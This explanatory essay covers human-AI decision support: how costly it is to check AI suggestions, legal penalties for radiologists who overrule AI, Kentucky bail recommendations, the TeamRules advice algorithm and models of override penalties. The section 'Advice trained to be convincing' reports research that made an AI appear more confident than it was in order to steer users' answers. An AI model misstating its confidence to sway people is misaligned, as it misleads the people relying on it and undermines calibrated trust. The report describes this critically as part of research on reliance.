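Programmers check software suggestions all day, and they leave more detailed records than radiologists do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code whenever the programmer paused. A common measure of the effort of checking is how long a suggestion stays on the screen before the programmer accepts it.

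Existing measures of the time programmers spend on code suggestions miss a good deal of the work done after a suggestion is accepted. The preview appeared in a single colour, so a programmer might accept the code just to read it with the usual highlighting. She might also accept several lines one after another and then check them together. In one study, 21 programmers completed coding tasks, watched recordings of their sessions and labelled each segment with an activity, such as accepting a suggestion with the intention of verifying it later. They labelled 3,137 segments and dealt with 1,096 suggestions. The resulting estimate of the share of time they spent interacting with suggestions was nearly double the estimate from existing measures.

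A hospital could make the same mistake if it timed a disagreement only until the radiologist clicked "accept", because she may return to the scan before she signs the report. But the programmers' checking time doesn't measure α, because a programmer often has no code of her own in mind when a suggestion appears, so there is no initial judgement for it to contradict. She has to check good suggestions as well as bad ones, so the effort comes more from receiving advice than from disagreeing with it. The study also used the August 2022 version of Copilot, which completed anything from a line to a function, so the timings don't apply to agents that write whole programs.

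### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

The deviation cost Δ includes legal risk. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record, so researchers have studied hypothetical lawsuits instead.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran one such experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which involved no AI. In the other four, an AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

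In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in each version, so the gap of almost 25 percentage points between the last two results is about as close as anyone has come to observing Δ. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, the relevant comparison is with the version without AI. Compared with that, a radiologist who misses a bleed is considerably worse off in front of a jury if the tool caught it, and perhaps slightly better off if the tool missed it too.

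Information about the AI's errors made jurors more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so after learning the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks this is because people tend to assume AI gets everything right. He expects the same information to help radiologists who contradict the AI, but the percentages Brown University reports are for the case where the two agreed.

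The order in which a radiologist works also affects how often people hold her liable for contradicting the AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 people another case of a missed brain bleed, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other she read it both before and after seeing the flag. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (75%) found against her, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read the second.

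The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. The two experiments used different participants and texts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI. This workflow reduces Δ but takes more of the radiologist's time on each case, because she has to read every scan before opening the AI's result, including the many on which she and the AI agree. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, added that the experiment can't be used to predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

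In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird argues that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is high enough to discourage radiologists from doing it. The researchers worry that patients will then undergo unnecessary follow-up scans and tests, which everyone pays for. Both experiments measured the behaviour of jurors, though, so they did not test this prediction about radiologists.

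Estimating Δ from verdict shares also requires knowing how likely the radiologist thinks a lawsuit is and how bad she thinks losing one would be. If one missed bleed in 50 led to a jury trial, a 25-point gap in verdicts would mean one additional lost case for every 200 bleeds missed against the AI's advice. Her estimate of the risk may matter more than the true risk, since Δ is the penalty she expects. In the 2026 survey, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one wrote that the tool could "frame" them.

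### When the advice departs from usual care

In both brain bleed experiments, the AI's recommendation was right about a finding any doctor would want to catch. When an AI recommends an unusual treatment, following it carries its own legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in 2023 and 2024 with a new American sample and added Germany, where court-appointed medical experts carry great weight in malpractice cases.

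In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version the patient is harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 1,202 Americans, rejecting standard advice lowered the average rating from 5.45 to 4.74. Rejecting nonstandard advice barely changed it, from 5.16 to 5.03.

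It might seem that people punish disagreement with an AI only when the AI recommends standard care. But a physician who rejects the standard dose in this scenario gives the nonstandard one, so she departs from the AI and from normal practice at once. Sorting the same four averages by the dose that the patient received separates the two:

| Dose given | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
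|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowers the American rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the physician gives. Giving the nonstandard dose lowers it by another 0.29, whatever the AI recommended. A physician who rejects unusual advice is therefore rated lower for contradicting the AI, but giving the standard dose offsets most of that loss.

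The German results are less consistent. Among 1,358 German adults, going against the AI lowered the reasonableness rating by 0.30 points for the standard dose, but by only 0.07 for the nonstandard one. The 248 German physicians showed the reverse, rating the nonstandard dose clearly lower if the AI had advised against it, while the difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that a penalty exists in both countries than of how large it is. Ratings of reasonableness are also less direct evidence of how a court would decide than verdicts are.

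### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Judges' bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence from real cases. Within a day of an arrest, a judge decides, usually in a few minutes on the phone, whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment produces a score that places each defendant at low, moderate or high risk of being rearrested or missing a court date. Until June 2011, the official on the phone could tell the judge the risk level, but without a recommendation. A new state law then made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk.

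Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout her study period, March 2011 to June 2013, which covers about 131,000 cases. Judges already had access to the risk level, so if a recommendation affects them only by informing them, the law should have had little effect.

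After the law took effect, release without money bail in cases below the high-risk cut-off rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Albright also found that the gap in lenient bail between cases just below the cut-off and cases just above it grew by 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of the cases just above the cut-off received lenient bail after the law took effect.

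One complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the change. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low-risk without a formula.

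Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can reply that state policy recommended release. The consequences of a mistake are therefore milder for a judge who followed the recommendation, whereas in the mock-juror experiments they became more severe when the decision went against one. Either change widens the gap that Δ describes.

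Kentucky provides little evidence on the second kind. The law recommended only leniency, so a judge who overrode it imposed harsher bail, and if the defendant then stayed in jail, nobody could find out whether release would have been safe. Albright offers anecdotes about penalties for deviating. For example, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Judges in Kentucky may also have followed the recommendation simply because they took it as a sign of what the legislature wanted, and the bail records cannot rule that out.

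The American Constitution Society (2018) examined Kentucky and Virginia and found that risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that individual judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright counted initial bail decisions and not time spent in jail. But the variation is a reason not to use one Δ for every judge in a state.

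### Having to give a reason

A Kentucky judge who wanted to override the recommendation also had to give a reason, but Albright reports that a few words to the official on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

A requirement like this adds a cost separate from α and Δ, because the judge bears it every time she overrules the recommendation, even when she is right, but never when she follows it. In Kentucky it took a few seconds, and Albright did not estimate its effect separately, so it may account for a small part of the increase in lenient bail. A written justification or a supervisor's review would take far longer. If a hospital required radiologists to write a report for each flag they overruled, accepting the flag would always be quicker.

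## When is contradictory advice worth the effort of considering it?

A hospital could let a diagnostic tool contradict a radiologist whenever they disagree, or only when the contradiction is likely to be worth her effort to consider. In 2022, Wolczynski and colleagues proposed a method for deciding this case by case, and they extended it in 2024. The method shows a prediction only if doing so should reduce the team's total loss from errors and effort.

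### The break-even rule

Let V(y, d) be the loss from a final decision d when the truth is y. If the system shows the radiologist a prediction ŷ that differs from her own judgement h, the expected team loss on that scan is:

p · V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p) · V(y, h) + α

When the system contradicts the person it advises, she adopts its prediction with probability p and otherwise keeps her own answer. In both cases, the effort of considering the advice adds α to the team's loss. If the system stays silent or agrees with her, the loss is just V(y, h), where h is her answer and y is the true one.

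The system does not know y, so it has to average over the possible truths. Suppose there are two possible answers and either kind of error has a loss of 1. Let q be the chance that the prediction is right. The two answers differ, so exactly one of them is right, and the radiologist is wrong with probability q. Silence therefore has an expected loss of q, while advice has an expected loss of:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α = q − p(2q − 1) + α

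Advice is worth giving when:

p(2q − 1) > α

The term 2q − 1 is the chance that switching answers corrects an error, minus the chance that it introduces one. Multiplying by p accounts for the cases in which she refuses to switch. Here are three scans with α = 0.1:

| q | p | p(2q − 1) | Loss if silent | Loss if advised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | advise |
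| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.62 | withhold |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.96 | withhold |

On the second scan, the prediction is only slightly better than a guess. On the third, the radiologist is almost certainly wrong, but she would keep her answer nine times out of ten despite the advice, so the effort of considering it slightly outweighs the expected gain.

Since 2q − 1 is at most 1, the system never advises someone whose p is at or below α, even if its prediction is certain to be right. With α = 0.1, a prediction must be right more than 55% of the time to be worth showing to someone who always accepts advice, and more than 75% of the time for someone who accepts it one time in five. If α = 0, any prediction that is more likely right than wrong is worth showing to anyone who might accept it.

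The same reasoning applies when one error is worse than the other. If a missed disease has a loss of 3 and a false alarm a loss of 1, flagging a disease that the radiologist ruled out has an expected gain of p(4q − 1), before subtracting α. If α is zero, the flag is worth showing when it is right more than 25% of the time. Advice that a patient is healthy when she thinks the patient is ill has to be right more than 75% of the time. With three or more possible diagnoses and equal losses, the rule becomes p(q − r) > α, where r is the chance that her own answer is right.

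### An earlier model in which advice saves effort

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) had already accounted for human effort when training an adviser. In their model, the person sees the recommendation first. She can accept it with no effort, or solve the task herself, which subtracts λ from her score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, λ is 0.2, and she is right 90% of the time when she works alone. She should then accept any recommendation with a confidence of at least 80%.

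Below that threshold the user does the task herself, so the model's accuracy there doesn't matter, and training can give it up to improve the recommendations she will use. On hospital data about patient deaths, a linear model trained this way was 0.4 percentage points less accurate but raised the team's expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760. But the utility calculated from right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and Bansal and colleagues found similar mismatches between the two measures on other datasets.

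Their model assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case and makes the best use of the confidence she is shown. Wolczynski and colleagues dropped both assumptions. In their setting, she also forms a judgement before any advice arrives, so advice that contradicts it can only add to her work.

### How TeamRules learns what to advise

Wolczynski and colleagues built the TeamRules algorithm to minimise the total team loss. It gives advice as if-then rules, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain during exercise, predict heart disease". An expert can read the rule and judge whether the reason for the contradiction makes sense.

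For each training case, TeamRules needs the features x, the truth y, the person's judgement h and an estimate of p. To provide these, the person first works through practice cases, reports her confidence in each answer, and accepts or rejects advice from an ordinary model. Estimating p from such records is a separate problem. The search for rules then works as follows:

1. A rule-mining program generates candidate rules, some predicting "yes" and others "no". In the 2022 loan tests, each rule had at most three conditions.
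2. The search starts with no rules, so the person decides every case unaided.
3. The algorithm picks a training case at random, favouring cases that contribute most to the team loss. If a current rule gives wrong or needlessly contradictory advice on that case, the algorithm tries removing or replacing it. If no rule covers the case, it tries adding one.
4. It recalculates the loss over all the training cases. It keeps a change that lowers the loss, and occasionally keeps one that raises it.
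5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, 500 times in the 2022 version and 2,000 times in the later one, and becomes less willing to keep harmful changes as it goes.

This procedure is called simulated annealing. Keeping some harmful changes early on helps the search escape a mediocre set of rules that no single change would improve.

The acceptance probability p affects which rules the algorithm learns even when α = 0. If the person would reject all advice on a case, it doesn't matter whether a rule gets that case right. The loss therefore weights each case by p, so a small set of rules can concentrate on the cases where the person is likely to accept advice. Mahmood, Lu and Yin proposed a related method that weights training cases by the person's confidence, because people accept advice more often when they doubt their own judgement.

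Once the rules are ready, a second test decides whether to show the advice on a new case. The 2022 version showed it if the estimate of p was at least 0.5. That threshold can be wrong in both directions. With α = 0.1, it withholds a prediction with q = 0.9 and p = 0.4, which has an expected gain of 0.32 before subtracting the effort of considering it. The same threshold shows a prediction with q = 0.55 and p = 0.6, which has an expected gain of only 0.06.

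The later version compares the expected loss from advising with the expected loss from staying silent, using a separate classifier trained on x to estimate q. When there are two possible answers and both errors count equally, this comparison is the same as the break-even rule. The later version also shows the person a confidence figure, which is the share of training cases covered by the advice rule that the rule got right. People accept confident advice more often, so p now depends partly on which rule the algorithm chooses.

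### Loan decisions when disagreement is free

The 2022 tests used five datasets and simulated people. One dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, covered loan applications. The simulated loan officers were right half the time on applications that were easy for a simple statistical model, and always right on the rest.

The officers differed in when they accepted advice. A "rational" officer accepted it only on cases where she was weak, and an "irrational" one only on cases where she was strong. A "neutral" officer accepted it for applicants with certain credit records, and she was weak on most of these. The researchers gave TeamRules exact information about when each officer accepted advice.

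They compared it with two other rule-based methods. HyRS takes the person's past decisions into account but ignores both p and α. Bayesian Rule Sets is trained only for accuracy and always advises. With α = 0, the total team loss is simply the share of wrong final decisions:

| Simulated officer | Alone | TeamRules | HyRS | Always advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
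| Neutral | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Irrational | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

Always advising works best for the rational officer. She rejects advice in the cases she judges well, and doing so takes her no effort, so withholding advice gains nothing and a system that tries to learn when to stay silent can only introduce mistakes. Always advising also performed best for rational people on two of the other four datasets.

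The irrational officer accepts advice only on cases she already gets right, so advice cannot help her. TeamRules learned to give her none, while constant advice nearly doubled her error rate.

The neutral officer is probably the most realistic of the three, and TeamRules reduced her errors by only 1.8 percentage points. On the other four datasets, it reduced neutral people's errors by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. So when disagreement carries no penalty, the main advantage of TeamRules over constant advice is that it avoids doing harm.

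TeamRules' advantage grows as α rises, but that comparison favours it, since the other methods were not trained to minimise α. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore also plotted wrong decisions against the number of contradictions. For rational and neutral people, TeamRules made no more errors than HyRS with the same number of contradictions, and this result doesn't depend on how contradictions are weighed against errors.

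They also tested a version of TeamRules that had to advise on every case, and it never had a lower total loss than the selective version. Finally, they replaced perfect knowledge of p with increasingly poor estimates. On the loan data with α = 0.3, TeamRules generally still beat HyRS until the acceptance model's accuracy fell to between 60% and 85%, depending on the type of person.

### How a weaker model can help a stronger person

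The 2024 tests, also with simulated people, covered heart disease, loans and staff attrition, which means predicting which employees will leave. The attrition data are fictional. For each task, the researchers simulated two patterns of human error:

| Task | Accuracy of rules that always advise | Accuracy of the two simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78% | 71% and 83% |
| Loans | 71% | 73% and 70% |
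| Staff attrition | 79% | 70% and 71% |

The experiments compared TeamRules with rules trained only for accuracy, and with three reduced versions of TeamRules that ignored p, α or both. Across values of α from 0 to 0.5, TeamRules generally added the most value, and where it could not help, it avoided the losses that other advisers caused. The rules that always advised did worst. Even when α = 0, they worsened the final decisions of the person who was 83% accurate at diagnosing heart disease.

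Yet TeamRules improved on that person's results with the same kind of rules. She was right about 83% of patients overall, but her accuracy was about 95% for patients aged 50 or over and only 60% for younger ones. If the rules are 78% accurate in both groups and their errors are unrelated to hers, they are right in about 70% of disagreements about younger patients but only about 16% of those about older patients. With α = 0.1, contradicting her about a younger patient is worthwhile if p is above roughly 0.25, while contradicting her about an older one is never worthwhile. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would have rejected the rules, even though they could improve her decisions about younger patients.

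When considering contradictory advice took a great deal of effort (α between 0.6 and 1), TeamRules mostly learned to give no advice, while the other methods caused large losses. The heart disease results come from a test set of only 127 patients, although the researchers repeated the simulations many times.

### The overconfident cardiologist

One case study, with α set to 0.1, simulates a doctor who diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women, and is 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. The accuracy gap is based on evidence that doctors misdiagnose heart failure more often in women. The simulated doctor needs help with her female patients but is hard to persuade because she is so confident.

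TeamRules gave 65% of its contradictory advice on women, although the doctor's overall accuracy of 87.5% implies that only about one patient in twelve was a woman. Its rules were more accurate and more confident than those of the adviser trained for accuracy alone, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice on women. The accuracy-trained adviser contradicted the doctor more often, including about many men she had diagnosed correctly, and left the team worse off than she would have been alone.

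The version of TeamRules that left out p also gave highly accurate advice on women, but that advice was less confident, so the decision-maker accepted it less often and it added less value. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the simulations that modelling acceptance adds value beyond modelling errors.

The researchers then simulated a second doctor with the same accuracy but only 60.5% confidence about women. Every adviser added more value for her than for the first doctor. TeamRules contradicted her more often, using less confident rules, because she needed less convincing.

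### When a missed disease counts three times as much

Another case study weighted a missed disease three times as heavily as a false alarm and set α to zero. The simulated expert missed 40% of heart disease cases in younger patients and was right about everyone else 95% of the time. The expert also accepted advice that a patient was ill more readily than advice that a patient was healthy.

TeamRules lowered the average loss per patient by 0.122, compared with 0.002 for the adviser trained for accuracy, which always gave advice. Among patients with the disease, TeamRules prevented 70% of her errors, and the other adviser prevented 26%. The total number of errors still rose by 17.6% because TeamRules led her to accept many false alarms, but the loss counted each false alarm only a third as much as a miss.

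Only 35% of TeamRules' contradictory advice was right, but that is still above the 25% needed to break even on a flag for disease. Among older patients, only 15% was right, and advising on this group raised the average loss by 0.014 compared with giving no advice. The overall benefit of TeamRules came from younger patients.

### Simulated people and an assumed cost

No doctor or loan officer took part in any of these tests. The later ones use a formula from *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) to simulate whether people accept advice. This has some empirical basis, since that paper fitted models of advice-taking to experiments with real people. But the researchers who ran the tests chose the values in the formula themselves, and the acceptance model in TeamRules was unusually good because it learned from simulated people who followed that formula.

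TeamRules added less value when the simulated person's behaviour was made noisy, and it sometimes did harm when contradictory advice also took more effort to consider. As a safeguard, the paper suggests trying each adviser with the person on practice cases and discarding it if it makes her results worse.

Real people do tend to accept contradictory advice more often when they are less confident in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from a study of 27 participants, in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident.

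The cost α has less support because the researchers varied it instead of measuring it. They defend simulation because it can test a method on many kinds of people and workplaces, and they note that experiments with physicians are expensive. They also accept that real experts may behave differently, and call for extended studies with them. Each expert in such a study would have to supply her own training data, which would take a good deal of her time before the adviser gave any useful advice.

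### What the person's disagreement reveals

The later version of TeamRules estimates q from the case features x alone. But an expert's disagreement with a prediction is also evidence that the prediction is wrong.

The person described earlier, who is right about 95% of older patients, says that one of them has no heart disease, but the classifier gives a 78% chance of it from the patient's data. With q = 0.78, the system would contradict her whenever p was above about 0.18. If her errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the chance of disease given both predictions is only about 16%, so the system should not contradict her.

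The training process partly protects against this mistake. It evaluates each set of rules against the person's recorded judgements, so rules that mostly contradict her when she is right tend to drop out. TeamRules also helped the simulated people even though they often knew things the data did not reveal. Some of them were right on every case that a statistical model found difficult. But the protection may have failed for the older patients in the case study with unequal losses, where the expert was right 95% of the time.

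Real experts can also draw on information outside the records. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found that human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions on specific cases even where the algorithm was better on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) adds that experts may contribute information even when their own predictions are poor, so comparing accuracy can't rule out that contribution. A natural correction is to estimate q from both x and h. This would require no new kind of data, because TeamRules already needs h for every training case, but there may be few examples of each kind of disagreement.

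### Silence towards stubborn experts

The third scan in the worked example had q = 0.95 and p = 0.1, and the break-even rule withheld the advice. Among 1,000 patients like this, the radiologist would misdiagnose 950 without advice and 860 with it. Withholding the advice gives up 90 correct diagnoses because, under the rule, the effort of 1,000 contradictions counts as much as 100 misdiagnoses.

At about a minute per contradiction, as in the study of brain scans, that effort adds up to about 17 hours of reading. The system also stops contradicting experts who always reject good advice, even though they least deserve to be spared. And once it stops contradicting an expert on such cases, it collects no evidence of whether she has become more open to advice.

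Much of this objection is about the value of α. If α is 0.01, the system advises on all 1,000 cases. If a missed disease has a loss of 3, a flag with the same q and p has an expected gain of 0.28, and the system advises even with α = 0.1. The 2022 version was less flexible, because its threshold blocked advice whenever p was below 0.5, even if disagreement carried no penalty.

The main argument for silence, made by Wolczynski and colleagues, is that too many contradictions lead experts to ignore even good advice. That may justify a higher α, but the model treats each case separately, so a hospital would have to estimate the harm to later decisions and build it into α by hand. Wolczynski and colleagues also argued in 2026 that a system should explain its policy of withholding advice, which would at least tell the expert that silence does not mean agreement.

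The framework can also look for advice that the stubborn expert will accept, as TeamRules did for the cardiologist. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) explores changing the expert instead, by adjusting people's confidence in their own judgement so that they rely on AI more appropriately. It estimates that perfect control over their confidence could improve team performance by 47.6%, because they would reject good advice less often, but it describes such control as unrealistic.

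### Advice trained to be convincing

An adviser that accounts for p, the probability that the expert accepts its advice, is rewarded for being persuasive. In the break-even rule, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the expected gain from a prediction that is probably right, even if the prediction is no more accurate. The rule does not distinguish between an expert who accepts advice because the evidence is good and one who accepts it because the display looks authoritative.

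In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to adjust the confidence that an AI reported. Making the AI appear more confident than it was improved people's final answers in experiments on four tasks, such as identifying a city from a photograph. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use.

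TeamRules reports how often a rule was right on the training cases it covered, so it does not inflate its confidence in this way. It becomes more convincing by choosing rules with a better record. In the cardiologist simulation, the more convincing advice on women was also more accurate.

A rule's stated confidence can be accurate and still mislead an expert, because it includes patients on whom she would have agreed with the rule. She needs to know how often the rule is right when she disagrees with it, and the researchers acknowledge that these rates can differ. In the study with unequal losses, contradictory advice from TeamRules had an average confidence of 86.5% but was right 35% of the time. The adviser trained for accuracy had a similar gap, with 95.5% confidence and 34% accuracy. Reporting how often a rule is right in disagreements would give the expert a better reason to accept or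 reject the advice, though it would often make the advice less convincing.

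## What happens when overruling the algorithm carries a penalty?

The break-even rule for advice treats the acceptance probability p as fixed, but p depends on the deviation cost Δ, because an expert who fears being wrong after overruling the software will accept more of its advice, good and bad. McLaughlin and Spiess modelled this effect in 2022. They call it "recommendation-dependent preferences" because a recommendation changes how much a mistake would hurt as well as what the person believes.

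In the model, a designer such as a hospital chooses a rule for what the software will recommend. The radiologist knows the rule, sees the recommendation, combines it with her private information, and picks either a safe action or a risky one. For her, calling a scan positive is safe, because the patient gets treatment or more tests, and reporting it clear is risky. For a bail judge, detaining a defendant is safe and releasing him is risky.

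These are the hospital's losses if a false alarm costs c₁ = 1 and a missed pneumonia costs c₂ = 3:

| Radiologist's report | Patient is healthy | Patient has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (safe) | c₁ = 1 | 0 |
| Clear (risky) | 0 | c₂ = 3 |

The radiologist expects the same losses, plus a penalty if she goes against the recommendation and is wrong. Suppose that the penalty is Δ₂ = 2 for a wrong risky decision and Δ₁ = 1 for a wrong safe one. Her two possible mistakes now have these losses:

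| Mistake | Software recommended "safe" | Software recommended "risky" |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | c₁ = 1 | c₁ + Δ₁ = 2 |
| Missed pneumonia | c₂ + Δ₂ = 5 | c₂ = 3 |

### How the penalty moves her threshold

Let b be the chance that the patient has pneumonia, given everything the radiologist knows, including what the recommendation tells her. Without penalties, reporting the scan clear has an expected loss of b · c₂, and calling it positive has an expected loss of (1 − b) · c₁. She should report it clear when the first is no larger than the second, which means when:

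b ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) = 1/4 = 0.25

If the software recommends "safe", a missed pneumonia costs her c₂ + Δ₂, and the threshold falls:

b ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

If it recommends "risky", a false alarm costs her c₁ + Δ₁, and the threshold rises:

b ≤ (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) = 2/5 = 0.40

For a patient with b = 0.2, the hospital would want a clear report, which has an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a positive one. But after a "safe" recommendation, the radiologist expects a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 from a clear report, so she reports the scan as positive. A patient with b = 0.3 should get a positive report, but if the software recommends "risky", she will report the scan as clear.

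The harm comes from the extra shift in the threshold, not from following a recommendation for the information it provides, which b already includes. The shift affects only patients whose b lies between the neutral threshold and the shifted one, so a radiologist who is certain of her diagnosis ignores the penalty however large it is. As the penalties grow, a radiologist overrules the software only when she is almost sure.

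McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty d for every override, right or wrong, such as having to write a justification. The thresholds become (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂) after "safe" and (c₁ + d) / (c₁ + c₂) after "risky". With d = 0.5, they are 0.125 and 0.375. If d is above 1, the radiologist will follow the software's recommendation to call a scan positive even when she knows for certain that the patient is healthy, which a penalty for mistakes cannot make her do.

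### What happens to the information only she has

An example in the paper shows what the hospital loses. The radiologist has a private signal H and the software has a signal M. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and neither helps predict the other. The patient has pneumonia exactly when H + M is at least 1, so it takes both signals to determine the diagnosis.

With costs of 1 and 3, a radiologist working alone reports a scan clear when H is at most 0.25. If software recommends "risky" when M is at most 0.5 and "safe" otherwise, and there are no penalties, she reports the scan clear up to H = 0.625 after "risky" and up to H = 0.125 after "safe". A penalty of 2 for defying "safe" lowers the threshold after "safe" to 0.083. An unlimited penalty lowers it to zero, so she calls every scan positive after that recommendation. Her private signal then has no effect on the decision,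 although it is as informative as the software's.

The example leaves the costs open. With costs of 1 and 3, the average loss per patient is as follows, assuming no penalty for defying "risky":

| Penalty for defying "safe" and being wrong | No recommendation | Two answers, cut-off at M = 0.5 | Two answers, best cut-off | Three answers, best cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
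| 2 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.127 |
| Unlimited | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.214 | 0.136 |

The penalty of 2 raises the loss by only about 2%. Even with the unlimited penalty, the patients do much better than they would without the software, because M is so informative. Over-adherence becomes dangerous when the software is much less accurate than the person. If a radiologist reads 95% of scans correctly, the software reads 70% correctly, and both penalties are so large that she overrides it only when she is certain, the hospital would do better to switch it off. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such cases exist. Without the penalties, a recommendation that she interprets correctly cannot make her decisions worse on average.

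### Recommending less often, or answering "don't know"

One remedy is to give the heavily penalised recommendation less often. With an unlimited penalty for defying "safe", the best cut-off in the example rises from M = 0.5 to about 0.57. This recovers some of the radiologist's information but reduces the loss only from 0.219 to 0.214.

The cut-off also shows that the best advice can differ from the best decision. If the software decided alone, it would choose "safe" whenever M was above 0.25, since a missed pneumonia is three times as bad as a false alarm. As an adviser, it should say "safe" only when M is above 0.5, even without any penalty, because that cut-off divides the patients into the two groups that are most informative to her.

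A larger improvement comes from adding a third answer, "don't know", that carries no penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess take the idea from Shashikumar and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 for software that predicts sepsis. In the example, it lowers the loss from 0.214 to 0.136 under an unlimited penalty. But it also lowers the loss from 0.188 to 0.125 when there is no penalty, because the radiologist learns more from three possible answers than from two. About four-fifths of the improvement under the unlimited penalty therefore comes from this extra information.

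The third answer, "don't know", also guarantees that some policy does at least as well as both the radiologist alone and the software alone. If the software always answers "don't know", she does as well as she would alone. If it always recommends its own best decision, she overrules it only when she expects to gain by more than the penalty, so the result is at least as good as the software's. The hospital can choose the better of these two policies. The argument assumes that her beliefs are accurate and that "don't know" carries no blame.

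Many systems show a risk score instead of a recommendation. A doctor may still read a high score as an instruction to order a test, and fear the consequences of ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range, where they are least useful for deciding what to do.

In the paper's example for this case, both errors have a loss of 1, and the chance of a bad outcome is the average of H and the score M. Suppose a wrong risky decision against a high score carries an extra penalty of 0.5. At M = 0.6, the person should choose the risky action when H is at most 0.4, but the penalty lowers her threshold to 0.2. If the system withholds the score, she uses a threshold of 0.5, which is closer to the right one. But withholding also hides scores at which she would have decided correctly, such as those just below 0.5. The best symmetric range to hide is about 0.43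 to 0.57, which undoes roughly a quarter of the damage the penalty causes.

Without a penalty, hiding a score from the decision-maker can only make her decisions worse. If she already sees the full score, an explicit recommendation adds no information, so in this model the designer should leave it out.

### Advising without knowing how people will respond

To find the best cut-offs, a hospital has to know the size of Δ and what private information its radiologists have, and it will rarely know either. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) looks for a rule that works without this knowledge. The designer has only records of past cases, each with the decision a person made unaided and the eventual outcome. The rule is "minimax optimal", meaning it gives the lowest expected loss under the worst human response that the records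 and a few assumptions allow.

The main assumption is that a person is at least κ times as likely to accept advice when her own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. At κ = 1, she is at least as willing to give up a mistake as a correct decision.

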